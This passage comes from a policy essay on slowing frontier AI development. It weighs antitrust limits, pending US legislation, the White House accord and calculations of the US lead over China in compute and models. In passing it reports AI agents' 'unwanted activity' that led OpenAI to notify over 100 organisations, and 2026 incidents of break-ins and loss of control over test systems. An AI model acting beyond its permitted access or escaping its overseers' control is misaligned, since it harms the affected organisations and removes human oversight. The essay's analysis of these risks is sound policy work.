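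Rules that apply only to release would let a company keep using its best model in secret. Westover adds that blocking deployments gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, and that the public would then know less about what the strongest models can do. Amodei's proposal covers internal use, apparently in part for this reason, but outsiders can see that use only if evaluators have enough access.

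The government could also apply a common rule unequally. It suspended Claude Fable 5 and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan reports. An official with the power to block any model could slow a careful company that had annoyed the government and leave its rivals alone. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process and protection against political favouritism.

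### The charge that rules protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei has this problem backwards. Freedom Bunker quotes him objecting that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that rules for labs with many lawyers let incumbents write the law and shut everyone else out.

Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, so Argil would probably not have to do anything. Once a company approached the frontier, though, it would need auditors, evaluators and tight security. These costs would be minor for Google but might stop a new competitor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress make this concern one of their tests for new rules. They want to avoid both putting cautious labs at a disadvantage and concentrating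 power in a few companies.

Protecting incumbents would not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, because fewer competitors meant slower development and less risk in Gan's race model. It would still be bad if the protected companies had little reason to improve or used their influence to keep the rules weak. Critics have reason to watch how the leading companies define the thresholds, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all support a standard they already meet.

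### Antitrust law and the White House accord

Companies could try to slow down together without a law, but in the United States they might break antitrust rules. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat such a pact under the Sherman Act as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If restricting output was the pact's only purpose, a court would find it illegal without weighing the safety benefits. If the limit was part of a legitimate joint project, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

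The companies would therefore be legally safer if they agreed to invest in safety research together while each set its own timetable, but this would leave them free to keep racing. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and Holland & Knight thinks government involvement, and possibly a new exemption, would be important. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law would avoid most of the difficulty because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Each company can also give outside evaluators access without coordinating with the others.

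The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the industry has to a common commitment. NDTV Profit reports that Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators. Having Meta and xAI sign is useful because they have the lowest safety grades of the leading American developers. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Controls and audits also don't limit how fast a company develops its models, so the accord barely changes the argument about unilateral restraint.

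### Congress in December 2026

By the start of December, Congress had passed no law that could slow every US frontier developer. Much of the dispute was over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state AI laws without creating federal rules to replace them. In an executive order that December, the administration threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that this effort had stalled in the courts.

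The June draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft by Republican Marsha Blackburn would override only state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

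A single federal law that preempts state laws could treat every company the same and still require less than a state would. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June proposal, says preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions that the federal law covers. In November, Amodei went further, saying a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can add to in most areas. He also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence when their carelessness causes harm.

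Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Some want much more than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. At least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join a united Democratic Party.

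Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, to have a better chance. He also suggests that Congress could make companies protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. If even this rule required defences against state-backed hackers, every US frontier developer might need something close to the pause that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

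## Whether a national slowdown would give Chinese developers the lead

A US law could make every American frontier developer slow down at once, but Chinese developers would remain free to continue. Opponents of slowing can therefore apply the original claim to countries, arguing that a careful United States would lose the lead to a less careful China.

### The objection

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

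The fear of a Chinese lead is partly military. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* imagines a China with much better AI that could break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could hardly respond with nuclear weapons, and it couldn't hack China in return because China's better AI would also defend it. If a slowdown gave China such a lead, the United States would be less secure and little safer from dangerous AI, since a Chinese lab would build the dangerous model anyway.

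Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that a country can win by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads there, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. In his view, Amodei's proposals would make this worse because they require an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw open weights. But this objection applies to rules on release, not to a limit on research compute.

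Amodei accepts much of the argument. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. He and Trump therefore disagree mainly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

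### A six-month slowdown and a seven-month lead

Sacks's argument assumes that China gains a month for every month the United States gives up. That is true only if Chinese developers keep their full speed when they have fewer new American models to learn from. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, which is the average gap since 2023, and then makes no progress for a set time. The result is:

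lead left = lead at the start − (Chinese speed × length of the slowdown)

Chinese speed is 1 if Chinese developers keep their usual pace, 0.5 if they slow to half of it and 0 if they stop.

| Length of US slowdown | Chinese developers keep full speed | They keep half their speed | They stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead | US 7 months ahead |
| 12 months | US 5 months behind | US 1 month ahead | US 7 months ahead |
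| 24 months | US 17 months behind | US 5 months behind | US 7 months ahead |

After six months, the United States is still ahead in every column. It loses the lead after seven months if Chinese developers continue at full speed, and after 14 months if they slow to half speed.

The middle column is closest to ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese models would be about twice as far behind if their developers couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese developers would probably slow down only later, though, because they could first keep learning from models that American companies had already released.

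Chinese developers would stop completely only if they had no useful ideas of their own or if Beijing made them stop. Their record in efficiency research shows that they have such ideas, so the last column effectively shows what would happen under an agreement between the two countries.

Still, a one-month lead is worth much less than a seven-month one. It leaves little time to fix software flaws before a Chinese model can exploit them, and the available indices couldn't distinguish it from no lead.

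### Forethought's argument from compute

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage is a "multiyear lead on compute", and that a lead measured in months of research is the wrong thing to protect. He takes pacing to mean capping research, for instance by limiting the compute that labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. That lets the country use its hardware for other things.

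His first calculation compares research speed. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Labs can run only some research in parallel, so he estimates that the US lab works about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The US lab could match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its compute. If it used 57% for research, which is twice the Chinese lab's compute, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast by the same square-root rule. It could use the other 43% for safety, security and customers.

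The second calculation concerns how much AI each country can run. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, or 9 units to China's 1. If China uses half of its compute for research, it has 0.5 units left for everything else. If the United States matches that research with 0.5 units of its own, it has 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. Parrack suggests that each US frontier lab could match China's research. If three labs did so separately, they would use 1.5 units and leave 7.5, still 15 times what China has left.

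Parrack treats this as insurance because, even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and field several AI defenders for every attacker. The researcher Lennart Heim made a similar case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), comparing AI systems to virtual employees whose number depends on a country's compute.

Compute is good insurance for the United States if it loses its lead but the two countries' models are about equally good. It is weaker insurance if the United States falls far behind. If Chinese models became clearly better at finding software flaws, a larger number of weaker American models might miss the same flaws every time.

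If US labs do research nearly twice as fast as Chinese labs, as Parrack's figure suggests, their lead should have grown steadily. Since 2023, however, it has varied between four and 14 months. The likely reason is that Chinese labs copy US models, which spares them some of the research. In that case, the speed advantage would protect the US lead during a slowdown only if US companies also made their models harder to copy.

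He also argues that pacing may cause little overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' unwanted activity. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. But accidents could still happen, and the country would then lose time to both the slowdown and the accidents.

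### Why estimates of the compute gap differ

Writers use compute ratios from 3.5 to 50, mostly because they compare different things. The last column of the table applies the Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of the ratio adds about 3.25 months of lead.

| Ratio | What it compares | Source | Lead it implies before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack | 6 months |
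| 9 | All US and all Chinese AI compute | Parrack | 10 months |
| About 10 | The same national totals in 2025 | RAND | 11 months |
| 16 | The top US labs and Chinese labs, including chips the Chinese labs rent abroad | Institute for Progress | 13 months |
| 50 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours | 18 months, if the countries' stocks came to match their production |

The choice of ratio affects how much Chinese labs seem to depend on American ones. A ratio of 16 implies a lead of 13 months, about twice the measured lead, so copying would have to be shortening the lead by about half. A ratio of 3.5 implies six months, which is roughly the measured lead, so copying would be shortening the lead very little. If the comparison between single labs is the right one, Chinese developers would lose less speed during a US slowdown than ChinaTalk expects.

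The table also shows that a multiyear lead in compute doesn't mean US developers could slow down for years. The lead presumably refers to how long China would need to match American hardware, but by the Institute for Progress's rule, a ninefold compute advantage puts US models only about ten months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.

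### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. In the first, the government limits what companies put into research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up much of its compute loses relatively few steps.

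The Institute for Progress's rule gives an idea of the amounts. Start with a lead of nine months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate once it allows for models that US labs haven't released, and assume that capability depends on research compute:

- If US labs halve their research compute, they lose one doubling, or 3.25 months, and keep a lead of 5.75.
- If they cut it to a quarter, they lose 6.5 months and keep 2.5.
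- If they cut it to an eighth, they lose 9.75 months and fall slightly behind.

The second case would be a 15% cap on labs that had been using 60% of their compute for research. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for a moderate cap, but only narrowly for a strict one. If the lead is seven months, as publicly measured, the strict cap would reduce it to about two weeks.

These figures may be too pessimistic about the first year or so. The rule describes the lead that goes with a given compute ratio, but the lead would probably take time to shrink to that level. A slower US frontier would also give Chinese labs less to copy. But the rule is based on past progress, and compute could matter more once AI does most of the research.

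In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building but test new models for longer before releasing them. If US labs held each model for six extra months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk thinks the true gap would probably stay the same and might widen.

ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the labs. That continued growth would protect the US lead, but it also means that delays would do little about recursive self-improvement. Release delays could be combined with cuts to research compute. If a six-month delay set Chinese labs back by even three months, it would offset most of the progress US labs lost by halving their research compute.

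### What could reverse the result

Both analyses depend on China remaining short of chips. By the same rule, doubling China's compute would shrink the US lead as much as halving US research compute would. Sacks said every month counts, but 80,000 Hours reports that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. In January the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China. Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry, so China itself is now blocking much of this supply.

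Chinese companies also get American chips by renting and smuggling them. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, it would be left with about 55% of its present compute, and the US lead should grow by almost three months. China is unlikely to lose all of that compute, since smuggled chips already in the country would keep running.

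The Commerce Department's new rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that some data centre operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese companies, and that officials will decide case by case. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the restrictions could push its GLM-5.5 model, due in November, into early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

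Other Chinese companies are less exposed to the controls. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and that middlemen may be able to rent computing capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The controls may therefore do more to change which Chinese company is closest to the frontier than to slow the country as a whole.

China could also make more of its own chips. For now it lacks advanced machinery and fast memory, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Futures Project expected China's main chipmaker, SMIC, to still be behind in 2027 and 2028. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Amodei guessed in 2025 that Chinese chips would probably catch up over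 10 to 15 years. The compute lead can thus support a short slowdown better than one lasting many years.

Theft could remove the lead at any time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A thief could take the newest model whether or not US labs had slowed down, so the risk of theft is not a reason to race. Parrack argues that slowing would give labs time to improve their defences. But after a theft during a slowdown, the thief would stay level with the United States for longer, because the next American model would be further away.

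Research automation is the hardest of these to judge. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly, and a Chinese lab that used its newest models freely might pass US labs that had to wait 60 or 90 days to use theirs. The Chinese lab would also need enough chips to run many copies of those models, and chips are the United States' largest advantage. A slowdown that left the United States one month ahead would be much riskier at this stage than earlier, because the next few months could decide who led from then on.

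### Policies to protect the lead

In the 2025 interview, Amodei said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. He preferred to rely on export controls as far as possible, because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead on safety. Anthropic still recommends this approach, along with faster adoption of AI in democracies.

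| Policy | What it does for the lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Slows the training of new flagship models in China | Middlemen can move to other countries |
| Tracking chips and enforcing export rules | Makes smuggling harder | Doesn't recover chips already in China |
| Measures against distillation | Slow improvements to existing Chinese models | Resellers and visible outputs still give followers something to copy |
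| Better security for model weights | Prevents a sudden loss of the lead | Takes longer than a few months |
| Faster US development | Widens the lead directly | Uses up the time that a slowdown is meant to provide |

The first three would take effect at different times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, because those labs use American outputs to refine models they have already trained. Limits on rented chips would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs for their flagship models. A government that wanted to protect a slowdown starting in early 2027 would therefore need both.

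Chip controls may become less effective over time. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. The controls could therefore help the US keep its lead during a slowdown in the next few years but make that harder in a later one.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy American policymakers. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead that was, nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

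Qian thinks people overestimate China because they count advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. She argues that neither advantage would change much during a slowdown.

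Policymakers could answer her by stating in advance how large a lead they need. For a 12-month slowdown, they would need a lead of more than six months if they expected Chinese developers to continue at half their speed, and more than a year if they expected them to continue at full speed. Anyone who rejected the slowdown after the country reached the stated lead would have to give a new reason.

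Companies have a commercial interest in the argument too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when he was facing questions over the misuse of Facebook data. He said limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind. Anthropic also stands to gain from policies that hold back Chinese competitors. These interests don't make the companies' warnings false, but they are a reason to rely more on measured gaps between American and Chinese developers than on what companies say about them.

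### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a country that cares only about its own interests shouldn't race. By racing they mean that a country's main aim in AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the best humans at every mental task, before anyone else. They represent the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, given here for the United States first and China second:

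| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets more by racing, whatever China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoffs from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. If development goes twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Governments also need time to make laws and agreements, and AI can't speed that up much.

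The lower number alone doesn't change the best choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also depends on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. Racing then gives the United States 2 under the original payoffs and 1 under the revised ones, while holding back gives it an expected payoff of 3 times the probability that China also holds back. Restraint is therefore better if that probability is above two-thirds under the original payoffs, or above one-third under the revised ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so these thresholds are illustrations.

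They are unsure what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race. They mention but set aside the possibility that a catastrophe such as human extinction would be much worse than an opponent's victory. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and the United States would do better to hold back even if China were sure to continue.

They also question whether AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage over everyone else, as the usual argument assumes. A country may need to be far ahead for that, and a rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. A rival that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

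In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers for a country that races: it might lose, it might provoke a war, and both sides might lose control of the AI they build. Rendall et al. think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American race could create the opponent that its supporters fear.

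Chinese companies are trying to catch up. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint. But a company's desire to sell a competitive model doesn't show that its government will accept any risk to be first. If Rendall and colleagues are right about Beijing, the chance that China would respond to American restraint with some of its own may be high enough to matter.

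### Whether the United States needs an agreement

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown" and the American lead is far shorter than that. They disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about China.

If Chinese developers keep half their speed, the earlier formula gives a slowdown of 14 months for a seven-month lead and 18 months for a nine-month lead. If chip controls added three months to the longer lead, it would allow 24. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is therefore possible without China taking part, though two years would require several favourable assumptions to hold at once. A five-year slowdown would need a 30-month lead, which is longer than any lead measured so far.

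Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate. This would use up part of its lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, but on the figures above, the United States would still be ahead after a pause of a few months. If the talks failed, he would have it resume development only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

Others want the US to build its lead before negotiating with China. Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate if US models are comfortably ahead, and Anthropic also expects safety talks to go best if the US is in a strong position. Fist and colleagues recommend a longer lead partly for the bargaining power it would bring. A country that expects to lose a race has a reason to end it, but it may also refuse an agreement that keeps it in second place, especially one with the country that is cutting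 off its chip supply.

AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), by the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands, argues that an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint in return. In 2025, Amodei doubted that such efforts would succeed. He understood that an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, and he guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought two rival powers would stop only if they saw compelling evidence that AI threatened them both, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than anyone had then, but they involved break-ins and loss of control over test systems, which fall well short of a threat to a whole country.

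An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A limit on compute would probably be easier to check than a limit on capability, because chips and large data centres are physical objects. Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology now, so that two governments that don't trust each other could still make a deal.
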